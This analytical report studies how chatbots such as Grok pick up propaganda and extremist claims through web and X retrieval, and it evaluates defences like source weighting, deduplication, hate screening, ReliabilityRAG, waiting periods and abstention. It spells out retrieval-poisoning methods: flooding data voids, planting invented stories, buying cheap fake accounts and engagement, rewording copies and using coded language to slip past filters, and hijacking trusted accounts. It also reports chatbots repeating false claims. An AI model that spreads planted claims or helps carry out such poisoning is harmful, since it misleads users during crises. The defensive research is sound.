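Refusals complicate comparisons over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But in 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. Suppose a chatbot declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 18 of the other 50 wrong, for a rate of 18%. If it then answers all 100 with the same accuracy, its rate doubles to 36%, although it has become no worse at telling true claims from false ones.

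Averages also depend on which chatbots an audit includes. In August 2025, false claims appeared in 57% of answers from Inflection's chatbot and 17% of Gemini's. Versions of the same product may differ too. In Alyukov and colleagues' *Model comparison appendix* (2025), Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of answers (only about three) and Grok-2 in none. Repeating a question makes the rate for that question more precise, but 13 questions are still a very small sample of Russian propaganda.

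Alyukov and colleagues' questions and data are public, so anyone can check their figures. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules in March 2025. NewsGuard also sells data for filtering out false claims, which gives it a commercial interest in high failure rates. That is a good reason to prefer audits that outsiders can repeat, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

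### Deliberate flooding and data voids

NewsGuard interpreted its results as evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods so that AI models learn them or find them in a search. Alyukov and colleagues think a better explanation is data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have written little about. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda would turn up in answers to many kinds of questions, but it appeared only when a narrow question both matched a Pravda story and fell into a data void.

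The intention to influence AI is well documented. The Cipher Brief quotes leaked documents about a Russian campaign to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This evidence doesn't show that the campaigns worked, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence.

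Their own finding weakens the flooding theory less than it seems to. A flood of weak pages should succeed only where there are few good ones. Pravda's absence from answers about NATO is evidence that the flood did not overwhelm reliable coverage. Both theories predict its presence in answers about obscure claims, because a network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week will fill many voids even if nobody targets them.

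An attacker can also create a data void. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen and claimed that he had died in it. Journalists had written nothing about him because he didn't exist, so searches for his name led to the propaganda. Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, reports in *AI and Data Voids* that several chatbots, including Meta's, repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi treats flooding and data voids as parts of the same problem.

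In experiments, Guerra and colleagues got invented claims into many answers using one page per claim. Liu and colleagues published articles about an invented concept and about a widely discussed opinion topic. Once an assistant had begun to cite the articles, details planted in them appeared in 32% of later answers about the invented concept but only 3.5% of those about the opinion topic. Liu and colleagues tested only one topic of each kind, but the gap is large.

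In Liu and colleagues' tests with little-discussed topics, one article on a site that an assistant often cited had more effect than over 20 similar posts on sites it rarely cited. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. If this holds more generally, Pravda's thousands of pages on its own domains are an inefficient way to reach assistants, and fewer posts on a network that assistants already search could have more effect.

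Blocking the Pravda network doesn't remove its stories from chatbots' answers. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead.

### From state propaganda to extremist posts

These audits indicate that assistants cite bad sources more readily when good ones are scarce, often fail to label them, and can cite biased sources when asked a loaded question. These patterns should also apply to extremist posts, but the audits' percentages don't.

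State outlets usually have known web addresses, so NPR could check citations against five databases of state-controlled and state-aligned sites. A list of sites can't classify posts on X, because a neo-Nazi's post and a police statement have the same domain. ISD encountered this problem when Grok cited posts by journalists from the Russian broadcaster RT and by pro-Russian influencers. ISD left the influencers out of its count, so its figures probably understate how much pro-Kremlin material Grok used.

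Counting blocklisted domains misses a lot of propaganda, even on the ordinary web. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results that people checked for Russian propaganda, contains 251 documents that supported a propaganda narrative but came from sites that were not on a blocklist. Of these, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Auditors of extremist content would have to read each post.

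Training against open hatred should lower the rate for extremist posts, but two other differences should raise it. The propaganda audits mostly use claims that somebody has already debunked, which is rarely true of a rumour in the first hour after an attack. The auditors also ask their questions in separate chats, whereas Grok's worst known replies came in public threads full of hostile posts.

### The missing measurement

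A useful audit of extremist posts would start with questions people really ask, which are easy to collect on X. Wack and Warren (2026) gathered 47,899 public requests for Grok to verify a post, made in January and February 2026, for *Fact-check?*. They used Grok's answers to study what people doubt, and did not measure how often Grok repeated propaganda.

The auditors would also need a log of every post the model read. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's collection named a source or gave a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Reconstructing what the model read afterwards is unreliable, because 11.5% of the questioned posts were no longer available by August 2026, and hateful posts are probably more likely than most to disappear. The best logs would have to come from the company behind Grok, because the search records that outside developers get may not match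 what the bot does on X.

Timing also matters. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* found that 11 chatbots repeated 28% of the false claims they were tested on in June 2025, when war broke out between Israel and Iran and two Minnesota legislators were shot. A monthly figure can't show whether chatbots repeat more false claims in the first hour of an event than in the third week. To measure that, auditors would have to prepare in advance and ask the same questions every few minutes once an event began. They would also need to ask each question several times at each interval, because Gemini's answers to identical questions in Alyukov and colleagues' audit disagreed 17% of the time about whether a false claim was true.

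The auditors could then test for contamination by giving the model the same context without the hostile posts. If the extremist claim disappeared from the reply, the posts would be the likely source; otherwise, training or the system prompt would be a better explanation.

The audit would have to be large, because contaminated replies may be rare. Wack and Warren's collection was a 10% sample, so people were sending Grok about 8,000 such requests a day. If one reply in 1,000 repeated an extremist claim, Grok would post about eight of them a day, all public. At that rate, an audit of 300 answers, the size of ISD's, would have a 74% chance of finding none.

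## Weighting and screening sources

An audit can only count contaminated replies after an assistant has written them, but developers can intervene earlier, in the software that fetches the posts. They can restrict it to certain accounts, rank some accounts lower, or have it filter out duplicate and hateful posts. These measures make an attack harder or more expensive, but they cannot supply a reliable post if nobody has written one.

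### Lists of accounts

Developers who use X Search, SpaceXSI's search tool for Grok, can limit a search to up to 20 accounts or exclude up to 20, but can't do both in one request. Thread fetches don't apply these filters, so a post by an excluded account can still reach the model as a reply in someone else's thread.

A list of allowed accounts is hard for an unknown account to get around. In the station bombing example, a list of police forces and news agencies would have kept all five copied posts out of the search results. But the developer has to know in advance whose posts will matter, and 20 names can't cover every city where a bomb might go off. If none of the listed accounts has posted about the subject, Grok answers anyway. According to *X (Twitter) Search*, Nous Research's guide to using Grok's search with its Hermes agent, such an answer has no citations and Hermes marks it "degraded".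 A developer who doesn't check for this could mistake the model's guess for something it found on X.

A list of excluded accounts leaves far more posts available, but an excluded person can open or buy another account. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, found that a fake account on X cost about 1.3 euro cents, so replacing all 20 excluded accounts would cost 26 cents. Exclusion works better against a well-known extremist, who can't buy back a large following so cheaply.

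### Minimum likes and views

xAI's earlier search interface, Live Search, also let developers set a minimum number of likes or views. Those settings no longer work. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models, tested the old interface on 13 July and received an error code meaning that xAI had removed it. LangChain's *Interface XAIResponsesXSearchTool*, a reference page for programmers, lists the current settings, which cover accounts, dates, images and videos. SpaceXSI's guide, last updated on 10 October, offers no setting for engagement, account age or hate speech either.

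The model itself can probably still set a minimum number of likes when it searches. SpaceXSI says Grok's keyword search accepts X's advanced search operators, and Grok's own description of the tool in July 2025 included such a minimum. A developer can ask for a minimum in the instructions but has no setting to enforce it.

A minimum level of engagement would exclude a hostile post that everybody ignored, which is probably the fate of most posts from new accounts. But engagement is cheap to buy. For €252, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares across seven platforms, an average of about a quarter of a cent each. Views on X were especially cheap, at €10 for 156,000, so getting a post past a minimum of 10,000 views would cost about 64 cents.

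On average, sellers delivered about 76.5% of bought engagement within three days, so some of it would arrive too late for the first hour after an attack. But a witness's post also needs time to collect likes, and a false accusation that many people want to believe may collect them faster. An engagement minimum is more useful a few days later, when many honest posts can meet it and X has had time to remove some of the fake engagement. Users can't speed up removal much by reporting fake accounts, since X removed only 2.5% of a sample within five days of the researchers reporting it.

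### Account age and reliability scores

A ranking system can give new accounts less weight, which limits the influence of someone who opens a hundred of them on the morning of an attack. An attacker can get around this by buying accounts early and letting them age, or by taking over an old one. An account's age is also a poor guide to its accuracy, since its owner may have been posting conspiracy theories for fifteen years.

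An account's record is more informative, but someone has to check it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, tried to automate the checking with a system called RA-RAG. It works in rounds:

1. The software turns claims from the sources into factual questions and has a model answer each question from one source at a time.
2. The sources vote on each answer, all with equal weight in the first round.
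3. Each source gets a score, the share of its answers that matched the winning ones. "I don't know" doesn't count.
4. The software converts the scores into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

A source's weight is the number of sources times its score, minus 1. With nine sources, one that agrees with the vote 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.1. When a user asks a question, the software goes down the list from the most reliable source until four have given relevant answers, then takes a weighted vote.

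Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine invented sources. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on general knowledge questions.

| Hostile sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

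Surprisingly, the method still helped when seven of the nine sources were hostile. This is probably because each hostile source picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so they rarely agreed with each other, while the honest sources usually did. Extremists who spread the same story do agree, and if the seven had coordinated, they would have won the first vote and the software would have learned to give their answers more weight.

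The researchers also scored a real X account that posts breaking news. They checked 244 of its posts from January 2025 using Google News and found 180 (74%) to be true, while the software estimated that 66% were. The software judged 79.5% of the individual posts correctly, not much better than the 74% it would have got by calling every post true. For two politicians whose claims PolitiFact had already fact-checked, it judged about 95% and 93% of the claims correctly. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortage of other sources on recent events, so reliability is hardest to estimate for the kind of post that live retrieval depends on.

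Scores also go out of date. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source may suddenly publish a lot of false material, for instance after someone hacks the account. The software updates its estimates only periodically, so the false posts carry the account's old score until the next update.

### The station bombing with source weights

The scoring rule for the bombing example multiplies relevance, freshness and source weight. With equal weights, the five copied posts ranked above the police statement. Suppose the system now gives the police a weight of 1 and new accounts a weight of 0.2:

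| Half-life | Each of the five copied posts | Police statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.636 × 0.2 = 0.127 | 0.150 × 1 = 0.150 |
| 24 hours | 0.887 × 0.2 = 0.177 | 0.566 × 1 = 0.566 |

The police statement now ranks first in both cases, but only narrowly with a half-life of one hour. In that case, a weight of 0.25 for new accounts would have put the copies back on top. Reposting them would do the same, because a brand-new copy scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With a half-life of 24 hours, the police statement would stay ahead of new copies until it was almost 42 hours old.

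If one of the posts came from a hijacked account with a weight of 1, it would score 0.636 with the one-hour half-life, more than four times the police statement's score. A weighted system is therefore more vulnerable to one hijacked account than to many new ones.

Without the police statement, the five copies score 0.127 each and take the first five places, just as they did without weights. Multiplying every available post's score by 0.2 leaves the order unchanged, so weighting doesn't help when all the posts are bad. The system would need to ignore posts below a minimum score, which might leave the model with nothing to read.

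### What is known about Grok's weighting

SpaceXSI has not said whether Grok's search, or its Top order, favours reliable accounts. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Musk wanted Grok's news summaries to cite "the most significant sources". He has also called X "the best source of news" and told its users that they "are the media now", but none of these remarks shows which posts rank first.

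The published system prompts are better evidence, because they affect how the model treats posts it has already found. In addition to the July 2025 instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, xAI has instructed Grok to distrust mainstream media or to avoid repeating official sources, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times analysis. Such an instruction could cancel out a ranking that put the police first. xAI has changed its prompts often, so these may no longer apply.

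Asking Grok which sources are credible wouldn't reliably show which ones it follows. Schuster and colleagues compared the sources that 13 models called more credible with the sources they followed when two tables disagreed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model clearly favoured one kind of source in its answers and the other kind when asked directly.

### Removing copies

Duplicate removal groups posts with the same or nearly the same text and keeps one from each group. In the bombing example, a model that reads only five posts would then see one copy of the repeated post and the police statement, even if the system gives both accounts the same weight. Duplicate removal also reduces the repetition that can make models prefer social media posts to a government source.

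The attacker's obvious response is to write five different versions. Language models can do this in seconds, and the experiment on copied reports suggested that different versions may even be more persuasive than copies. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include findings from Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts. Cyabra found that newer fake accounts use AI-generated text and images to blend into conversations, whereas older bots posted spam in bulk.

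Software can catch reworded copies by comparing meaning instead of words, but then it may merge independent reports. If three strangers each write that they heard two explosions, their posts together are better evidence than one alone, and a system that keeps only one post loses that evidence. Schuster and colleagues add that removing duplicates is much harder in real collections than in their experiment, and that doing it without regard to the source would be a mistake. If 50 accounts copy a police statement, the system should keep the version from the police. It could also give the model the number of separate accounts that made the report, although fake accounts can easily inflate that number.

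### Screening for hate speech

A screening program estimates how likely each retrieved post is to be hateful, and the system removes posts that score above a chosen threshold or flags them for the model. The simulated discussions with a hostile first speaker suggested that this is a reasonable way to keep open abuse out of the context.

How well screening works depends on how common extremist posts are in the search results. Suppose a program catches 90% of extremist posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If one post in 2,000 is extremist, as in the estimate for the Dolma training collection, screening 2,000 posts removes about 40 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 extremist ones. If 15 of the 20 results for a movement's slogan are extremist, the same program removes 13 or 14 of them and probably keeps all five harmless ones.

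That second result is too optimistic, because the other five posts may quote the slogan to criticise it. A program that reacts to the slogan would flag them too, and the model would lose the explanation that the user needs. Screening also doesn't help much on the thread route, where the user may be asking about the hateful post itself.

Extremists avoid screening by using coded language, such as the number 88 or the meme about Jewish surnames. Once a program can detect one code, they can switch to another, which will work until moderators notice it. Putting a slogan in an image also avoids a text filter, but this matters only if the model can view images.

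A language model that reads the whole post and the author's earlier ones would recognise more coded language, but it would answer more slowly and cost more to run. It would still let through a politely worded false claim about a suspect's religion, as would a check on the finished reply like the one xAI announced in July 2025.

### Answering from each source separately

The model normally reads all the retrieved text together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing the passages into groups, having the model answer from each group alone, and combining the answers. A planted passage can then spoil only one group's answer. For some questions, the researchers could prove that the final answer would meet a minimum quality, whatever the attacker wrote in a limited number of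 passages.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, built on this idea with an algorithm that also uses the search ranking:

1. Retrieve the ten highest-ranked documents.
2. Have the model answer the question from each document alone, and drop any document that produces "I don't know".
3. Have a second model compare every pair of answers (up to 45 pairs) and mark a pair as contradictory if it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more.
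4. Find the largest set of documents with no contradictory pair. If two sets are equally large, choose the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. Give the model only that set, and have it write the final answer.

Ten documents can form only 1,024 sets, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. The number doubles with each extra document, so for 50 documents Shen and colleagues drew 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents, and ran the same procedure on the samples.

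They tested the algorithm by replacing one of the ten documents with a false one. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on 100 questions about the news:

| Method | No false document | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| Xiang and colleagues' method | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The algorithm prevented most of the damage and barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. It didn't always do best, though differences of a few points mean little with 100 questions. On a set of trivia questions with the false document ranked first, it scored 60%, while a rival method, AstuteRAG, scored 66%. It also requires up to ten extra answers and 45 comparisons for every question, which would be expensive for an assistant that answers millions of them.

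*RAGRank*, one of the defences listed in the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), adds a source's authority to its retrieval score. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a way of combining passages that provably limits how far planted ones can shift the meaning of the result. It also requires a minimum level of accuracy, because a system could otherwise avoid repeating false claims by refusing every question.

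### When most of the sources are dishonest

To see why ReliabilityRAG works, suppose the second model never makes a mistake, and that seven of the ten documents are honest and three are false. The seven honest documents agree, so they form a set of seven. A false document contradicts every honest one, so any set containing a false document has at most three members. ReliabilityRAG therefore picks the honest set. The same argument holds whenever fewer than half of the documents are false.

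The guarantee is weaker when the second model can make mistakes. Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are false and the error rates are low enough, the chance of choosing a false one approaches zero as the number of documents grows. In simulations with ten documents, the risk stayed near zero until about three were false.

They consider a small number of false documents realistic because search engines have spent over twenty years fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. A list of the newest posts has much less protection. In the bombing example, five of the six posts are false, and the algorithm fails at one of two points. The police statement says that officers have not identified a suspect, so when a user asks who did it, the model may use that statement to answer "I don't know", and the algorithm then drops the statement in step 2. If the model instead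 answers that nobody has been identified, and the second model marks this as a contradiction, the five copies form the largest set and the police statement loses five to one.

Source weights don't fully solve this. In a simple weighted vote, five new accounts with a weight of 0.2 each would match the police's weight of 1, and a sixth, costing another 1.3 cents, would outvote the police.

Removing duplicates first works better. It leaves one copy of the attacker's text and one police statement, and ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by rank. The police statement wins if the ranking includes source weights. This works only if the police statement survives step 2 and the attacker has posted identical text, because five reworded posts would not be removed as duplicates and would win again.

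*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* makes the same point about planted web pages. Existing defences either filter out suspicious documents or combine independent ones, but in a data void the planted pages look ordinary and few independent sources exist to compare them with. Weighting and screening therefore help most on well-covered subjects, where an assistant was already less likely to make mistakes.

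### Witnesses and minorities

Critics can object that source weighting favours established institutions and silences witnesses and minorities. The first person to report an attack is often a bystander with a few dozen followers. In the bombing example, a genuine witness with a newly created account would get the same weight of 0.2 as the five people blaming a minority.

Institutions can also be wrong about their own conduct. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in May 2020, the police first described a "medical incident" and did not mention that an officer had knelt on his neck. A 17-year-old bystander's video on Facebook showed what had happened. A system that gave a weight of 1 to the police and 0.2 to unknown accounts would have favoured the misleading version.

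Schuster and colleagues take this objection seriously, although they think trust in institutions is generally good. They write that no ranking of sources is right in every context, that special interests can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view on matters such as race and gender. Scoring accounts by their record avoids some of the problem, because an unknown person can earn a high score. But RA-RAG measures reliability by agreement with other sources, so someone who is right when all the others are wrong loses points.

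One reply is that ranking without source weights isn't neutral, because it favors people who post often, post most recently or have many friends who share their posts. In the bombing example, it gives all five places to accounts that blame a religious minority, and leaves out any member of that minority whose denial scores lower on relevance. Some weighting may therefore protect minorities, depending on who is attacking whom.

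Another reply is that a low weight doesn't have to mean exclusion. A system could reserve one or two places for accounts without a record, after removing duplicates so that a single campaign can't fill them. It could also let trust spread between accounts. Shen and colleagues mention an old defence against web spam that starts from a small set of pages people have checked and passes trust along their links. Similarly, a witness on X could gain weight when a trusted local reporter shares their post. Both measures help some witnesses, but a witness whom no reporter has noticed yet would still depend on the reserved places, which would also be open to convincing liars.

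*Data-Void Exploits* concludes that telling deliberate disinformation from a minority or emerging view may ultimately require human judgement. It suggests marking thinly supported claims as such, without dismissing legitimate content from people who are rarely heard. The objection is therefore strongest against lists of allowed accounts, which exclude every unknown witness. It is weaker against moderate weights, especially if the system treats the police as an authority on whom they have arrested but not on whether their own officers behaved properly. That would require weighting each account by subject instead of giving it a single number.

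## Freshness filters, warnings and abstention

Source weights can rank a police statement above five copied posts, but only once that statement exists. Until then, developers can limit how new a post can be, warn the user, or have the assistant abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that reliable evidence is missing. People use "freshness filter" for several measures: a date range, a slower drop in ranking for older posts, a waiting period for unknown accounts, and a special mode for breaking events. Each stops different posts and has a drawback for users who need news immediately.

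### Date ranges

A date range excludes every post from outside a chosen period. It is useful for keeping out posts from the wrong year.

A date filter is a poor tool against fresh rumours, at least in Grok's search. SpaceXSI lets developers set the range only in whole days, which begin at midnight UTC. A developer could exclude today's posts by ending the range at the start of the current day, but the effect would depend on when the question is asked. If somebody asks about the station bombing at ten past midnight and all six posts are from the previous day, the filter removes none of them. If the person asks at noon and all six are from that day, it removes them all, including the police statement. A developer who adds a time to the date gets no limit at all, because SpaceXSI's software doesn't apply dates in that format.

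A date range that ends yesterday can keep out a rumour, but it also hides today's evacuation notices and road closures, which is a serious drawback for a user near the station.

### Slower decay

A longer half-life removes nothing from the search. In the bombing example without source weights, it narrowed the gap between the copies and the police statement, but the copies still ranked higher.

Slower decay can also give the user old news. Suppose the police publish a second statement that names a suspect. Its relevance is 0.55, because most of it is about the charges, and its score is also 0.55 because it is new. The first statement, in which the police had no suspect, scores 0.566 with a 24-hour half-life, so it ranks slightly higher. With a one-hour half-life it would score only 0.15. The order may not matter if the model reads both statements and their dates, but with the 24-hour half-life,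 a model that reads only the higher-ranked statement would give an outdated answer.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period holds back posts from unvetted accounts until they reach a certain age, while posts from vetted accounts such as the police go straight through. In the bombing example, a one-hour waiting period excludes the five copied posts, which are only half an hour old, so the model reads only the police statement. The software doesn't need to recognise the posts as copies or judge their claims.

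Half an hour later, the copies are an hour old and return. By then the police statement is two and a half hours old. Without source weights, the scores are:

| Half-life | Each of the five copied posts | Police statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.9 × 2^(−1) = 0.450 | 0.6 × 2^(−2.5) = 0.106 |
| 24 hours | 0.9 × 2^(−1/24) = 0.874 | 0.6 × 2^(−2.5/24) = 0.558 |

After the waiting period, the copies are back in the first five places. The wait has helped only if something changed in the meantime, such as the police naming a suspect or reporters checking the rumour. An hour would have been too short after the Sutherland Springs shooting.

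A longer waiting period gives reporters more time but also delays honest witnesses. A bystander's post that one exit is blocked may be useful for only ten minutes, so a one-hour wait would make it worthless. For a question about reactions to a rocket launch, the delay has no benefit. A waiting period also doesn't stop a campaign that spends months building up a slogan, and it doesn't help when someone tags the bot under a five-minute-old post and asks whether the post is true.

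### Special modes for breaking events

Software can also detect signs of a fast-moving event and apply stricter rules only while it lasts. The assistant might then require more sources, lengthen the waiting period, or show links instead of writing an answer. Most users would never notice these restrictions because they would apply to only a few subjects at a time.

Google sometimes withholds AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that a summary may not appear for breaking stories and says the company has limited summaries in data voids. Google designed AI Mode, its more chatbot-like product, to show ordinary links when the system had little confidence in its answer, and expected this to happen more often with current events. People who get links instead of an answer can still read the news, so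 this restricts them less than a filter that hides recent pages.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, measured how often summaries appear for new topics. The researchers took 863 topics that were trending on Google on 19 December 2025 and searched for each one and a related query. Summaries appeared for 8.1% of these searches. The rate was 4.8% for queries that had started trending in the past five days and 12.7% for older ones. By comparison, summaries appeared for 93.8% of searches about what individual American politicians are known for. The researchers think the low rates may be a deliberate safeguard, although their data can't confirm it.

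The safeguard failed at least once. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, people were already searching for who had won, and the summary named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, had declared him the winner. Google's earlier post *AI Overviews* had described limits on satire and on some uses of content written by ordinary users, but this joke still got through.

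### A minimum score

An assistant can also abstain when no post reaches a minimum score. In the bombing example, suppose the half-life is 24 hours, posts from the police have a weight of 1, posts from new accounts have a weight of 0.2, and the model may read only posts that score at least 0.3.

| Available posts | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police statement and five copies | 0.566 | The assistant answers from the police statement |
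| Five copies only | 0.177 | The assistant abstains |
| The same posts as in the first row, but one copy comes from a hijacked account with a weight of 1 | 0.887 | The rumour ranks above the police statement |

This solves the problem that weights alone could not, because all five copies fall below the minimum. A hijacked account defeats it.

The minimum score has to suit the half-life. With a half-life of one hour, the police statement scores 0.150, so the assistant would abstain even though the police had published something. A statement that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.3 after one half-life, so a short half-life soon excludes official statements too, unless the sources keep posting.

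The minimum also excludes witnesses whose accounts have low source weights. Relevance and freshness can't exceed 1, so a post can never score more than its source weight. A post from an account with a weight of 0.2 can't reach 0.3, however relevant and recent it is. Together, the weights and the minimum amount to a list of allowed accounts, with the same disadvantages for unknown witnesses. Lowering the minimum to 0.15 would let a witness through, but also the five copies.

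An assistant that abstains can still give the user useful information. It could say that it has found no reliable report of who was responsible, give the time of its search, and pass on whatever the railway company has announced about trains.

### Google's notices above search results

In 2020, Google introduced a notice above the results of searches with no close matches. In 2021, it added another for breaking news, which begins "It looks like these results are changing quickly". Google trained its software to show this notice when a topic is developing fast and "a range of sources hasn't yet weighed in", and the notice suggests checking back later. This trigger is practical because software can detect a narrow range of sources without having to determine which claims are true. In 2022, Google added a third notice for results of doubtful quality.

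*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Google showed the banners. The researchers gathered social media posts from 2006 to 2023 that linked to a page of search results, because such links can steer people into data voids. They ran the 1.4 million different queries in those links through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and scored the quality of the websites in the results from 0 to 1.

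| | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with the notice about poor quality | 301 | 221 | 0 |
| Queries with the notice about fast-changing results | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of result pages with an average quality of 0.5 or less | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |

About 1% of the queries produced a notice, nearly always the one for searches with no close matches. Notices about fast-changing results were rare, as expected, since many of the queries were years old. In October 2023, Google displayed the notice about quality on only 0.45% of the pages that scored 0.5 or less. Robertson and colleagues trained a model on Google's own decisions to find similar pages. With high confidence, it identified 58 times as many pages as Google had marked in October and 29 times as many in March.

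Google may also have given some unnecessary warnings. Only 17.9% of the pages with a quality notice in October 2023 had an average score of 0.5 or less. But the scores rate whole websites and leave out large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, so a bad post on Facebook would not lower a page's score. Some of the notices that look unnecessary were therefore probably justified.

The notices were also unstable. In June 2024 the researchers reran the 301 October queries 73 times, roughly every four hours. The quality notice always appeared for 40 queries, never appeared for 166, and came and went for 90. (The other five returned no results.) *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) shows two screenshots, taken hours apart, of results for "vril lizard" (mythical creatures that supposedly control politicians' minds), and only one has the notice.

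Queries limited to a single website never received a quality notice, even when that website was the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Google has argued that it should respect people who choose to look for low-quality content. That is reasonable if they typed the restriction themselves, but not if they clicked a search link someone else had written. It would be even less reasonable for an assistant, because the model writes the query and the user may never see it.

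In August 2024 the quality notices disappeared. Williams reports that the team checked on several computers in different US states and found none. Results had not improved enough to explain this, since average quality rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 between the first and last rounds, and many queries that used to get a notice still returned poor sites. Google made no announcement. In August 2026, Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* still described the notice, so the company may have brought it back or left an old page online.

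### Whether chatbots receive such signals

Someone who reads only a chatbot's answer doesn't see the notices on a search results page. Alyukov and colleagues therefore propose that search engines pass their data-void notices on to the chatbots that use their results. They add that little is known about whether any chatbot does this. The simplest way would be to add a line to the model's context saying that few reliable sources cover the subject.

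SpaceXSI's guide for developers describes no such signal. Developers do get a count of the posts that Grok fetched, so they can tell whether it found any, but the count doesn't show whether the posts came from news agencies or from strangers.

Nous Research's Hermes agent has a signal of this kind, a "degraded" mark. According to the agent's guide, the mark means that a search limited by account or date found no posts and Grok answered from its training. That training would not cover a bombing that happened an hour ago, so such an answer could only be a guess.

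SpaceXSI's guide neither confirms nor contradicts this. It explains that Grok reads the posts it fetches and answers with citations, but doesn't cover searches that find nothing. A developer can check a case by looking at the post count. A count of zero would mean Grok had no posts to answer from. A higher count is harder to interpret because thread fetches ignore the filters and add to the total.

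Hermes doesn't flag uncited answers if the developer set no filters, so a broad question about the bombing could produce an unsourced guess with no warning. When Hermes does flag an answer, relevant posts may still exist, because some active accounts intermittently fail to appear in searches, according to Nous Research. An assistant that abstained after one failed search could tell a user that the police had published nothing when they had.

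People who use Google directly don't get much explanation either. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an audit by Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student in Australia. Google displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" for some searches, most often those about political figures and sensitive political topics. Users can't tell from the message whether the cause was too little reliable information, a technical problem, or a decision by Google not to answer, and only the first would be a reason to distrust the links below.

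### Whether warnings change what people believe

Earlier research summarised by Robertson and colleagues found that labels on social media posts can reduce how much people believe and share misinformation, and that warnings in search generally help people judge biased or poor results. However, a 2024 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people that a source has an unknown reputation may slightly reduce their trust in accurate sources. This matters in the first hour after an attack, because most honest witnesses have unknown reputations too.

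Those studies tested labels on posts and warnings in search results. A chatbot's warning is part of the same text as the claim it warns about, so readers may miss it. In the experiment with invented topics, only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited planted content included a warning. Warnings may also come late, and one answer from Meta's assistant put its caution in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that it was better to have such caveats than not, but doubted that they do much good after several paragraphs that repeat disinformation.

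Repeating the claim can itself do damage. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford discusses an experiment in which people used either Perplexity or Google to research subjects with little reliable coverage. Perplexity generally did better, but it sometimes increased belief in false information. Rutherford also cites other research showing that the more often people hear a story, the more likely they are to believe it. An assistant should therefore give its warning first and describe the rumour briefly, if at all.

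Users can also ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that this usually produces a better answer. It should work best when the model overlooked better sources. In the first hour after a bombing, a second search may return the same few posts.

### How often assistants decline to answer

Chatbots now decline far fewer questions about the news than they did in 2024. NewsGuard reported that they left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024, 11.5% in June 2025, a month of war and political violence, and none in August 2025. The last column below is calculated from NewsGuard's figures.

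| | Declined to answer | Repeated the false claim | False claims as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 11.5% | 28.5% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 35% |

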